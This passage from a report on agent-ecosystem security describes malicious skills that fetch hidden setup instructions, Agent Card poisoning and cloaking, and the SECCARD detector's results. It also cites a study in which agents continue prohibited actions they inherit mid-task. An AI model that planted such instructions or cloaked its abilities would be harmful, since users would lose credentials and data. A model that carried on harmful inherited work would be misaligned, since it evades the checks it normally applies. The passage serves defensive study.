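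The skill contained no malicious code. It included an instruction to follow setup documentation on an outside website that appeared to belong to Stitch but that AIR controlled. At first the link led to the genuine documentation, and every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill safe. Once the skill was widely installed, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which counted roughly 26,000 agents this way.

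AIR is the only source for that number and for the claims that some of the agents ran on corporate accounts and that AIR could have taken full control of all of them. The Hacker News advises scepticism because AIR was launching its own managed skill marketplace and used the report to promote it. But outsiders can check how the skill got in. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces the submission, the review and the file itself on GitHub. The file was still publicly available on 23 September, three months after AIR published its report.

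The method is well supported, but the number of agents it reached is uncertain. If the 26,000 figure is accurate, it is stronger evidence than an installation count, because each agent had to follow the replaced page and run the script.

A registry that compared the skill with the version it had reviewed would have found no difference. But all the copies depended on one website, so taking that site down would have disarmed every copy that had not yet used it. SiliconANGLE reports that AIR's researchers also counted more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, that drew instructions from unverified outside sources. This is again the company's own figure, and it measures exposure, since most of those sources may be harmless.

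### The cloned skills that Zenity found

A real attacker took the same patient approach a few weeks later. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign on skills.sh, a skill registry run by the cloud company Vercel. The attacker cloned Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and its skills, then published the copies under a lookalike organisation name.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
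|---|---|
| 5 July | skills.sh first shows installations of the cloned skills, which are still harmless |
| 11 July | The attacker adds malicious setup instructions, and the skills reach eighth place on the registry's trending list |
| 13 July | The attacker publishes a related malicious package on PyPI, and defenders spot it in under two hours |
| 20 July | The attacker tries PyPI again, and defenders spot the package within an hour |
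| 1 August | Zenity finds the skills, which are still trending |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove the skills and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity |

The main skill files described legitimate tasks. The harmful command was in a secondary setup document, which the agent was supposed to open only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Other skills in the family referred the agent to the skill that contained this document, so a skill with no malicious command of its own could still lead to the theft of passwords and access keys.

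By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installations across the family of skills. Zenity stresses that this figure counts installations, not users or victims. One person can be counted many times, and the total adds up several skills that often came from the same repository. Individual skills repeatedly showed counts near 300,000, so if people typically installed the whole family together, the number of separate installations could be closer to 300,000 than to 1.7 million. The total also includes installations made while the skills were clean, and it doesn't measure how many agents opened the setup document or sent anything to the attacker. Zenity doesn't know how many people lost data.

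Defenders caught the attacker's Python packages on PyPI within two hours, but the malicious skills stayed up for about three weeks. PyPI had people and companies watching for malware, including Amazon's scanning service, which helped report the first package. The two cases aren't fully comparable, because that package contained the code that did the stealing, whereas the skill contained instructions for the agent to fetch it from elsewhere. We also can't tell from one attacker how quickly either registry usually reacts.

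TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that, besides this family, Zenity found dozens of other skills with malicious or dangerous behaviour, and hundreds of empty package names that it believes were reserved for future attacks.

### How common malicious skills are

Liu and colleagues produced the most careful large measurement of malicious skills. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp and searched them for 14 suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment with fake passwords and keys and recorded what it did. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 skills that remained and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. One actor had made 85 of the 157 from a single template, each imitating a different brand.

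The true number is higher. The researchers checked a 10% sample of the candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks their tests had missed, which suggests about 80 more. Another 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired during the 60-second test, and it is unclear how many of those would have done harm.

Other counts are far higher, mostly because they cover ClawHub during or soon after an attack or accept weaker evidence. In late January and early February 2026, the ClawHavoc campaign flooded ClawHub with skills that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the differing totals from two security teams, Koi Security and Antiy CERT. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports a separate scan of ClawHub's history, and *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026)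 uses the platform's own labels.

| Source of the count | Skills examined | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 on two catalogues | 157 malicious (0.16%) | Behaviour in isolation, then two reviewers |
| Koi Security, in Bhardwaj | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 malicious (11.9%) | The company's audit |
| Antiy CERT, in Bhardwaj | ClawHub's historical repository | 1,184 malicious | The team's analysis |
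| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | A historical copy of ClawHub | 76 malicious | Automated flags, confirmed by hand |
| Bitdefender, in Unit 42 | OpenClaw skills from the first few weeks | About 17% malicious | The company's analysis |
| *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* | A crawl of ClawHub | Over 30% suspicious or malicious | Labels on the platform |

The last figure is the least useful as an estimate of malice. In Xiong and Zhang's data from June, ClawHub's language-model scanner had labelled 22,862 skills "suspicious" and only one "malicious". Koi's and Antiy's totals differ partly because Koi counted only the skills then on offer, while Antiy also counted archived ones. By mid-February Koi had raised its own total to 824, in a marketplace that had grown to more than 10,700 skills. Attackers also republish the same skill under new names and accounts, and *Exploring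 the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* counts each copy separately. None of these numbers is a current rate for all skills, but together they show that a single busy attacker can change the rate a lot.

### Who can list the affected installations

Containing a malicious item starts with finding out who has it, and usually nobody can produce a full list. Liu and colleagues noted in January 2026 that no agent vendor ran a central registry that could track every deployed skill. Users can also copy a skill from GitHub or a colleague without any registry recording it.

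Registries' installation counters don't identify the people who need to be warned, and their totals can be wrong in either direction. Xiong and Zhang left ClawHub's installation counts out of part of their analysis because the reported data undercount, while the skills.sh total overstates the number of people affected. In AIR's demonstration, the best record of affected users was the list of email addresses that AIR had collected. A real attacker would have a similar record and no reason to share it. Similarly, operators of remote MCP servers can see who connects, but they may be the attackers.

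A company can search its own machines for the account names, file hashes and network addresses that Zenity published. Zenity also advised defenders to check their agents and network logs. OSV, a public vulnerability database, issued numbered entries for the attacker's two PyPI packages, so automated tools can check whether a project has them installed.

Outsiders can lose access to the evidence as well. ClawHub's published skill files used to be available in a public Git repository, and researchers can recover deleted skills from that kind of record. When Xiong and Zhang tried to refresh their copy in June 2026, the repository was inaccessible, and it still was on 19 July. The text of user comments also disappeared. They found that 1,601 of the 65,175 listings from June were missing in July, but a missing listing alone doesn't show whether its author withdrew it or ClawHub removed it for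 safety.

### What removal does

Registries do act on reports. They removed skills quickly after Zenity's warning, and within 30 days maintainers had removed 147 of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported. *SkillProbe* (2026) reports that ClawHub also scans skills after publication, using VirusTotal and a language model. Three outside services scan skills on skills.sh, according to Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026). By contrast, neither skills.rest nor skillsmp enforced central vetting when Liu and colleagues collected their data.

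Delisting a skill does not uninstall it. TechRadar reports Zenity's warning that users remain at risk until they remove the cloned skills by hand. The published accounts of the AIR, Zenity and later campaigns do not mention any registry notifying the people who had installed the skills. By comparison, Google can disable a Chrome extension on users' machines after identifying it as malware.

Copies of a malicious entry can also survive after the original is removed. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign that began in July with imitations of popular coding skills. The attacker's original account is gone, but on 26 November AIR counted 487 public repositories that still held the malware. Of these, 413 were forks, and another 20 belonged to a real developer whose repositories the attacker had accessed with a stolen GitHub token.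 One malicious skill was still listed on skills.sh with passes from three security audits. The count is AIR's own, but it illustrates why closing one account isn't enough. Taking down a single website would have disarmed AIR's skill, but it wouldn't disarm these copies because they contain the malware themselves.

Attackers can also return under a new name. In February 2026, when ClawHub removed a malicious entry that posed as its official command-line tool, Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* identified an active variant with a nearly identical name and almost 100 installations.

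The official MCP registry has the clearest published procedure. Under its *Moderation Policy*, the registry removes malware, spam and broken servers, but not servers that are merely low quality or have security vulnerabilities. It checks that publishers control the names they publish under and leaves scanning server code to others. Anyone who finds a malicious server should report it first to the package registry that hosts it, such as npm or PyPI, and then open an issue on GitHub.

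To remove a server, the maintainers change its status to "deleted". Its metadata normally stays available through the registry's API, and they erase or overwrite it only in extreme cases, such as when the metadata itself is unlawful. Keeping the record is sensible because other catalogues copy the registry, and a catalogue that requests recent changes can learn of the removal from the "deleted" status. If the entry vanished, these catalogues would receive no signal and would have to keep checking for missing servers. A member of the teams behind Microsoft's NuGet and Visual Studio marketplaces raised this problem in *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers* while the registry was new.

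A registry can flag a malicious server by changing its status, but that change only reaches the catalogues that draw on the registry. The MCP Registry documentation recommends that catalogues keep each server's status up to date and says they may prefer to drop deleted servers, but it requires neither. A client that already has the server's address or package can keep using it without consulting any catalogue, so changing the status in the registry doesn't cut off the client's access.

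Even deleting a malicious skill from every machine may come too late, because it may already have run and installed separate malware. For the campaign that ThreatRoundup describes, AIR advises affected users to wipe and reinstall the whole computer, and to use a clean device to replace every password and key the computer held.

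## What agents' descriptions of themselves can be trusted for

When the orchestrator in the airport example looks for an agent to plan the route, it learns about each candidate from the candidate's own Agent Card. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* compares an Agent Card to a business card, since anyone can print one identifying themselves as a doctor.

### What is on the card

Version 1.0 of A2A defines 14 fields for a card and requires eight of them.

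| Fields | Required? | What the publisher enters |
|---|---|---|
| name, description | Yes | Free text about the agent |
| skills | Yes | A list of abilities, each with a name, a description and keywords, and often sample requests |
| supportedInterfaces | Yes | The web addresses where clients can reach the agent, in order of preference |
| version, capabilities, defaultInputModes, defaultOutputModes | Yes | A version number, optional protocol features, and the formats the agent accepts and returns |
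| provider | No | The organisation's name and website |
| securitySchemes, securityRequirements | No | How clients have to log in |
| documentationUrl, iconUrl | No | Links |
| signatures | No | Digital signatures over the card |

*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) counts four fields of an agent's card as free text that a model will read: the name, the description, the skills and the provider. The field list in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* also allows a description for each login method and each protocol extension. An orchestrator that copies the entire card into its model's context includes those descriptions too, so a careful application copies only the fields it needs to choose an agent.

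A card can meet every formal requirement whatever its publisher writes in these fields. Google's reference describes a skill as a set of behaviours "that the agent is likely to succeed at", so even an honest entry is a prediction by a publisher who wants the agent to be given the work.

The orchestrator's model chooses an agent by reading the agents' cards, before the orchestrator logs in to any agent or sends it a task. Checks on the login, the messages or the agent's output therefore come too late to stop a card from affecting the choice. The cards of agents that the model doesn't choose can also influence it, because their text is in the same context and may stay there for the rest of the task. If the cards came from a registry, the model may act on text from a publisher whose servers the orchestrator never contacts.

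Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) shows that instructions in a card can steer an orchestrator's model when the application puts the card directly into the model's context. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also cite a controlled study by Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar (2026), in which manipulated cards redirected orchestrators to addresses the attacker controlled.

### What a signature proves

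A client might want to rely on a card in four ways, and a signature helps with only two of them.

| What the client wants to know | What a valid signature adds | What the client still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Who published the card | The holder of a particular key signed it | A reliable link between that key and an organisation |
| Whether anyone has altered it | Any change to the signed content makes the check fail | Confidence that nobody has stolen the key |
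| Whether it is true | Nothing | Evidence of what the agent does |
| Whether it is safe for a model to read | Nothing | An inspection of the text, or limits on what the model can do after reading it |

To sign a card, the publisher puts it into a standard form with a fixed order of fields and fixed spacing, so that copies with the same content are identical byte for byte. The publisher then computes a signature with a private key and attaches it. The client puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. Signing is optional in A2A, but Ghumare notes that the protocol's Python and JavaScript software kits already include functions for this, and recommends checking signatures on the client side above any other security measure.

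The signature shows who signed the card only if the client knows whose key was used. A signed card can include the address of a list of public keys. If the client trusts whatever key it finds there, an impostor's card will pass, because the impostor can sign it with their own key and include the address of their own list. Lotfi and colleagues identify the lack of a trust model for signing keys as one of the protocol's vulnerabilities. Ghumare advises clients to check the signature and then decide separately whether they would give work to the organisation behind the key.

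Even an unsigned card provides some evidence of its origin if it is fetched from the agent's own web domain. A2A Project's *agent discovery* observes that this method reduces discovery to finding the right domain. But an attacker can register a new domain cheaply or break into an existing one. A signature helps after a break-in if the attacker controls the web server but not the signing key, because the attacker's replacement card fails the signature check.

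Administrators inside one company can go further by tying each card to an approved identity for the running software and then making the card tamper-evident, as Red Hat proposes. A rogue program in the company's cluster could no longer impersonate the payment processor just by publishing a card. The scheme depends on somebody having approved the identity, and separate companies on the open internet have no common administrator to do that.

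Models can't make up for missing keys by reading agent cards more carefully. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A2ASECBENCH*, a security benchmark for A2A. They gave the model that chooses agents one genuine card and ten slightly altered copies, all in valid format, and asked it to find the genuine one. On average, the five models tested failed in 82.0% of travel cases, 81.6% of healthcare cases and 82.8% of finance cases. Random guessing would fail 91% of the time, so reading the cards helped only a little. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 4, are no longer current. Better ones might spot clumsy copies, but two equally plausible cards don't contain the information needed to tell which publisher is real.

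### Skill claims when everyone follows the rules

An agent card's contents could be false even if every card were signed. Lotfi and colleagues reached this conclusion by asking whether A2A would protect its users if every participant followed it perfectly.

The researchers started from the text of the version 1.0.0 specification. They used language models to extract definitions in one pass and rules about behaviour in another, then merged the output into 929 formal statements and checked these against the source. Only 283 of the statements described a state or a change of state. The researchers used those to build a finite-state machine, which maps every condition an interaction can be in and every permitted step between conditions. It has 37 states and 76 transitions, running from the discovery of an agent to the end of a task.

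A model then searched the map for missing checks. A candidate vulnerability counted only if an attacker could follow the entire path using permitted steps, even when all parties met every requirement and recommendation and turned on every optional safeguard, including card signing. The map clearly helped. Given only the specification, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed nine attacks over two runs, and all nine failed the same verification, mostly because a rule already prohibited them.

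Five runs with the map produced 17 distinct candidate flaws, and automated verification discarded one. Three of the paper's authors reviewed the remaining 16. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate and rejected four because existing rules would have prevented them. The reported precision of 73.3% is 11 out of the 15 non-duplicates. Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of real flaws that the search found. At that precision, the score implies 100% recall. Nobody has an independent list of A2A's flaws to check that recall against, so the precision figure is more useful.

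Of the 11 vulnerabilities, two concern discovery, one concerns the start of a task, four concern its execution, and four concern pauses in which an agent waits for more input or a login. They include paused tasks that never time out, the loss of a user's identity along a chain of agents, and conversation contexts that other clients can enter. All are gaps in the written rules rather than faults in a particular product, and a company can add its own protections. The researchers reported the two they considered most severe to A2A's maintainers, whose steering committee is working with them on changes.

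Every field in a skill entry is the publisher's assertion, and the A2A protocol offers no way to verify, certify or test it. A malicious agent with a validly signed card can advertise an ability such as medical billing, receive confidential records, copy them and send back invented results, all without causing a protocol error. Lotfi and colleagues confirmed the gap with a formal model in Alloy, a tool that searches for counterexamples to a stated rule. Alloy found one under A2A's existing protections but none once the proposed fix was added.

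Unverified agent cards are arguably a vulnerability, because an orchestrator may choose an agent and send it private data within seconds, using only its card. People manage without a web standard that checks whether a plumber's website is truthful, but they can ask around and read reviews before hiring.

The proposed fix is for a third party to sign a certificate that ties together one skill, the agent's identity, its signing key and a period of validity. Before giving an agent a sensitive task, the client would check this certificate against certifiers it had chosen in advance, ignoring any key address on the agent's card. This would give the client someone to hold accountable for a false claim.

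However, somebody would have to write a testable definition for each kind of skill before a certifier could certify it. Ghumare points out that A2A gives skills only names, tags and examples, with no defined meaning. "Plans toll-free routes" could mean that the agent usually avoids tolls, that it always does, or that it covers one country. Lotfi and colleagues also acknowledge that a certificate would not cover what the agent does at run time. An A2A agent's owner can replace everything behind the card without the client noticing.

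### When the card is accurate but incomplete

A card can also mislead by omission. In the part of A2ASecBench that Li and colleagues call capability cloaking, an agent's card lists only harmless abilities while the software behind it has others. They write the hidden part as a difference between two sets:

hidden abilities = actual abilities − declared abilities

An honest agent has no mismatch between its description and its behavior. The researchers put one cloaked agent into a system built from the official A2A sample code, with a host agent and three remote agents all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They adapted the system to travel, healthcare and finance and ran ordinary tasks. They counted the attack as successful if the system did not detect the mismatch.

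It succeeded every time, which isn't surprising, because A2A agents are opaque to their clients. It also lowered the system's score on harmless tasks from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance. A company that tracked the quality of its agents' work might notice drops that large, but a more careful attacker would try to avoid disrupting harmless tasks.

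Li and colleagues also tried a commercial-grade filter, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, but only against the benchmark's four other attacks, so their results don't show whether it would help with spoofed cards or cloaked agents. They recommend that the protocol cryptographically bind an agent's identity to its capabilities, and that applications flag behaviour that doesn't match the agent's card.

### What public cards look like

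To learn what publishers put on real cards, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues requested a card from each of 36.1 million registered domains in the March 2026 index of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They found 310 distinct valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains.

That figure undercounts A2A agents. The probe covered registered domains, but an agent often has its own subdomain, as in the sample addresses that both Ghumare and A2A Project use. It also could not reach cards in private registries or behind a login. The researchers discarded any file without all eight fields that version 1.0 requires, which would exclude many cards written for earlier versions. The 310 are best read as a sample of the agents that companies openly advertise on their main websites.

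Two people independently labelled each of the 310 cards benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.804, where 1 is perfect. All ten disagreements were between benign and suspicious. After discussing them, they settled on 282 benign cards, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious.

Both annotators labeled only the text and didn't test what the agents did, so an agent labeled "benign" could still be cloaked or dishonest. The sample contained one malicious card, which is too few to estimate how common such cards are, beyond saying that they were rare on public websites in 2026. That card promoted its publisher's service, unlike the malicious skills in ClawHavoc and similar campaigns.

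### The card that recommended itself

The card belongs to an agent called Einstein, which analyses cryptocurrency data. Most of its description is ordinary marketing, including claims of 94.7% accuracy and unusually wide support for agent protocols. A sentence in the middle states that Einstein should be the top recommendation when someone asks for crypto agents or blockchain analytics tools.

Both annotators called this malicious, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues classify it as ranking manipulation. There is a good case for their view, because the sentence about recommendations states a conclusion without giving reasons, whereas an accuracy figure is a reason to choose the product, and the reader can ask for proof of it. The sentence makes most sense as a message to a machine compiling recommendations. OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit this kind of text in their tool directories.

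On the other hand, "malicious" suggests an intent to harm, and nobody has shown any. Companies have tried to rank higher in search results for decades, and whoever wrote the card may have thought of this as the same kind of work. The sentence contains no command and nothing hidden. If Einstein were the best tool for the purpose, a user who followed the recommendation would have no reason to complain.

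An orchestrator doesn't need to determine the publisher's motives, though. It can ignore the sentence when comparing agents, because the sentence contains no information about what Einstein does, and judge Einstein on the rest of the card. Excluding Einstein is harder to justify on this evidence. A checker with only the labels "benign" and "malicious" can't distinguish between ignoring a sentence and excluding an agent, which is a good reason to add a label between them.

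### A layered check before the first contact

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built such a checker, SECCARD, around ten kinds of manipulation in three groups. Some are meant to get the agent selected, through direct instructions, inflated claims or messages to the checker. Others misrepresent what the agent can do, for example with skills that are harmless separately but dangerous together. The rest conceal something, through lookalike characters, padding, deceptive addresses or missing fields.

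The first layer checks that the card has the required fields. The second has two parts, one of which applies fixed rules that check for warning signs such as instruction-like phrases, superlatives, mentions of passwords or payments, invisible characters, and skills that don't fit the agent's stated purpose. Each sign adds points. A score of 3 to 7 classifies the card as suspicious, and 8 or more classifies it as malicious. This part doesn't use a language model, so prompt injection in the card's text can't override the rules.

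The other part is a language model acting as a judge. It has no tools or memory, so a card that deceives it gets a wrong label but no access to anything. The judge reads only some of the card's fields, so its check fully protects the orchestrator only if the orchestrator's own model reads those fields and no others.

The Einstein card shows why SECCARD uses both fixed rules and language-model judges. The rules rated the card suspicious because of its superlatives and oddly precise accuracy claim, while the judges rated it malicious. SECCARD leaves each company to decide what to do when the two disagree.

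The researchers tested nine models as judges on three sets of cards. The first was the 310 real cards. For the second, they randomly chose 60 of the benign real cards and made ten altered versions of each, one for each kind of manipulation. This set contained the 600 altered cards and the 60 originals for comparison. The third was 260 malicious or suspicious cards that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from scratch.

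| Judge | Real cards: bad ones caught | Real cards: benign ones flagged | Altered cards caught | Untouched cards flagged | Synthetic cards caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% |
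| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 86.3% | 15.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 0.0% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4% | 44.0% | 64.2% | 26.7% | 63.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 100.0% | 46.5% | 56.8% | 26.7% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% |

For the real cards, "bad" covers both suspicious and malicious, and either label from the judge counts as a catch. Scoring is stricter for the altered and synthetic cards, where a malicious card counts as caught only if the judge labels it malicious. This partly explains why Phi-4 caught every bad real card but fewer than half of the synthetic ones. Phi-4 also flagged nearly half of the benign real cards, so its perfect score on the bad ones is weak evidence that it can tell the two apart.

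GPT-5.5 did best overall. On the altered cards, it caught all 60 cases of ranking manipulation, while Claude Opus 4.8 caught 75%, GPT-5.4-mini 52% and Phi-4 17%. All six commercial models caught at least 97% of the direct instructions. So most models find persuasion harder to detect than commands, just as agents found it harder to resist in earlier experiments with tool descriptions. Resisting an attack is also a different ability from judging a text. Claude Opus 4.8 acted on almost none of the poisoned tools in Shaikh and Montaruli's test, but here it flagged a quarter of the benign cards.

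The 60 untouched cards are a random sample of the 282 benign ones, so each judge's false-positive rate should be roughly the same on both. But Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 5.0% of the sample and 25.9% of the whole set, and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 15.0% and 45.7%. Gaps that wide are very unlikely to be chance, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues do not explain them. GPT-5.5's gap is small enough to be chance, but 5.0% is still a safer estimate of its false-positive rate than the 1.7% emphasised in the paper's abstract.

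All these results are for the judge alone, so they don't show how much the fixed rules add. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could revise a card after seeing a checker reject it. The experiments measured whether judges recognised bad cards but didn't test whether those cards would have fooled an orchestrator.

### Why most flags can be wrong

GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 bad real cards (89.3%) and 14 of the 282 benign ones (5.0%). The person reviewing the flags needs to know how many are correct, and 25 of the 39 were (64%). Annotators had labeled only one of those 25 cards malicious and the other 24 suspicious.

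The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common bad cards are. If *p* is the proportion of bad cards, *r* the proportion of those that the judge catches, and *f* the proportion of benign cards that it flags by mistake, then

share of flags that are correct = *r* × *p* / (*r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

In the sample, *p* was 9% (28 of 310). The table applies GPT-5.5's *r* and *f*, unchanged, to a registry of 10,000 cards as the number of bad cards falls.

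| Bad cards in 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 903 (9%, as in the sample) | 806 | 452 | 64% |
| 100 (1%) | 89 | 491 | 15% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 9 | 496 | 1.8% |
| 1 (0.01%) | about 1 | 496 | 0.2% |

The judge is equally good in every row. False flags stay near 500 because nearly all the cards are benign, while correct flags fall with the number of bad cards. In the third row, a reviewer would have to read about 56 flagged cards to find one bad one, and would probably stop paying attention well before that.

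When bad cards are rare, a lower false-positive rate helps far more than a higher catch rate. Even if GPT-5.5 caught every bad card, the share in the third row would rise only to 2.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite catches fewer bad cards, but at its false-positive rate of 0.7%, the share would be about 10%. That false-positive rate is based on two mistakes in 282 cards, so the true rate could easily be several times higher. The model also missed nearly a third of the attacks in the altered cards.

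A registry can divide 500 false flags among several reviewers over a few days. An orchestrator working without a human has to decide immediately, and if it rejects every flagged card, it turns away one legitimate agent in twenty. This matters little when there are dozens of route planners to choose from, but the task fails if the rejected agent is the only one offering the service.

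## How a compromise passes from one agent to the next

If the orchestrator in the airport example acts on a malicious tool description from the weather server, the harm may end with that task, or it may spread to the agent that plans the route, the user's later tasks and other people's agents. Researchers have described four ways a compromise can spread beyond the first agent. Each removes a different boundary that responders would like to rely on for containment.

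| Route | Boundary that disappears | Task of containment it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| An agent relays a tainted result as its own message | Between a stranger's text and a colleague's | Finding who is affected |
| Agents share a memory, a file or a conversation | Between one task or user and the next | Undoing lasting effects |
| An agent receives credentials meant for another | Between the user's authority and the agent's | Withdrawing the malicious agent's access |
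| An agent copies the attacker's instruction into what it writes | Between one incident and the next | Stopping the spread |

When the orchestrator relays a tainted result, the route planner receives a message from a correctly logged-in client. Nothing in the message shows that one sentence came from the weather server. A responder who searches the route planner's logs for the malicious server will find nothing, because the two never communicated directly.

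Agents often continue unsafe work that is already under way. Wu, Ying and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab tested this in 20 scenarios in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). They gave agents either a normal task or a record of earlier steps already heading towards a prohibited action, with an instruction to continue. Across four model set-ups, agents carried out prohibited actions in 0% to 5% of normal tasks and in 40% to 95% of inherited ones. The inherited record also led to harm 5 to 45 percentage points more often than a direct request for the same thing, so an agent that refuses a harmful request may still continue harmful work in progress. With only 20 scenarios, 5% is a single case. The record also took the place of the agent's own history, which probably influences an agent more than a message from another agent does, so relayed messages may have a weaker effect.

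Agents can also have connections that nobody planned. Wu and colleagues started two supposedly separate containers with the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent, and passed data from one to the other over a shared network. Another tool, Harbor, gave each project its own network and blocked the transfer. To cut off an affected agent, an operator has to know about every such connection.

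### Conversations that belong to no one

A2A groups related tasks into a context so an agent can remember a client's preferences and earlier approvals. Each task belongs to the client that created it, but a context has no owner. Lotfi and colleagues trace one of their two most severe findings to this gap. The specification lets a client start a new task inside an existing context by supplying the context's identifier, and it doesn't require the server to check whose context it is. Any client that can log in and knows the identifier can therefore join someone else's conversation.

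The agent may then answer the intruder using the victim's history. The intruder's messages also become part of that history, and the agent draws on them in the victim's later tasks. Deleting the intruder's task doesn't correct those later answers, so responders still have to work out which ones depended on it.

The attack requires a valid identifier. Nobody can guess one that is long and random, so the practical risk depends on how often identifiers leak, for example through logs. Lotfi and colleagues propose that the server record who created each context and reject anyone the owner hasn't authorised. An authorised participant could still poison the conversation.

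### Requests that lose the user's identity

The other finding is that each agent in an A2A chain can identify only its immediate caller. Each agent identifies itself to the next when they connect, but the protocol has no field for passing along the original user's identity.

Suppose the route planner is malicious and passes part of the job to an honest toll-payment agent, which needs access to the user's toll account. The payment agent's request for a login credential travels back through the route planner and the orchestrator. To the user, it seems to come from the orchestrator, with no record of which agent asked or how many agents lie in between. The company that issues the credential can't see the chain either. If the user approves and the credential travels down the chain, the route planner can keep a copy and use it later.

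Responders must cancel the credential to cut off that access, but they first have to learn that the route planner had it. The proposed remedy is a signed record of the user and the chain, and credentials that only their intended holder can use.

A2A's steering committee is working with Lotfi and colleagues to address these two findings. The researchers used formal models like the one they built for skill claims to confirm both gaps and check their fixes. They established flaws in the rules but have not shown anyone exploiting them in a deployed service.

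### How often a bad exchange becomes harm

A later agent may notice that something is wrong and stop. Agent-Canary-MAS, which Liu and colleagues published in October 2026, measures how often this happens. It covers three protocols: A2A, the decentralised Agent Network Protocol (ANP), and Ant Group's Bot Coordination Service (BCS), which routes messages through a central coordinator.

The researchers wrote 975 pairs of tasks in healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel, with 3 to 11 participants in each task. Both tasks in a pair had the same goal, agents, tools and starting data, but in one of them a properly registered participant misused something it was allowed to publish or send, such as its own description. The researchers ran both tasks in every pair on MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra, for a total of 5,850 runs.

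In one finance task, a coordinator looks for a service that can report whether a batch of payments has been approved. The attacker changes the description of its own service so that the coordinator picks it, which counts as a local success. The attack causes harm only if the agent handling the payments then accepts the false status from that service and acts on it. The table gives the range of averages across the three models.

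| Protocol | Local success | Share of local successes that changed the task's outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | 97.6–99.9% | 82.8–85.5% |
| ANP | 87.3–91.6% | 62.8–81.4% |
| BCS | 72.2–90.5% | 82.0–97.0% |

How often an attack got through was a poor guide to how often it caused harm. On ANP, unauthorised content got through in 89% to 97% of cases, but only 7% to 19% of those cases ended in harm, because later agents rechecked the claims or asked for evidence. Routing attacks on ANP and BCS got through less often, in 48% to 67% of cases, but at least 93% of those that got through changed the outcome.

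The attacks most relevant to metadata target the capabilities that agents advertise. On A2A, these attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time, and 81% to 83% of the successes caused harm downstream. This is good evidence that a false description can do damage through agents that never read it. The experiment didn't require later agents to pass anything on to new victims, so it doesn't show self-sustaining spread.

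The source of the harm was hard to find from each protocol's ordinary logs. A model that read those logs had an F1 score of 20.0% for A2A, 0.0% for ANP and 69.0% for BCS. Adding records that linked the participant chosen, the agent that received its message, the agent that relied on it and the resulting change raised the scores to 100.0% for A2A, 93.9% for ANP and 92.6% for BCS. The model examined only runs already known to have ended in harm, an advantage that responders to a real incident wouldn't have.

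Liu and colleagues also tested a guard that checks whether a message has the authority for what an agent is about to do with it. On 195 finance pairs with MiniMax-M3, the guard cut local success from 86.1% to 53.8%, and the share of successes that caused harm from 65.5% to 31.2%. Multiplying these averages gives a rough overall harm rate of 56% without the guard and 17% with it. Completion fell from about 99.8% to 95.1% overall, and to 76.7% for capability attacks on BCS. The tasks were simulations with a single attacker, and the same model ran the agents and judged the outcomes, so the agents and the judge may have shared some errors.

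### Instructions that copy themselves

Early work showed that a prompt could spread like a computer worm. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi's Morris II copied itself between email assistants that automatically stored incoming mail and drew on it when writing replies. In 2024, Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* showed that instructions could spread directly between communicating models. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes both as foundational but limited to particular applications and hand-built attacks.

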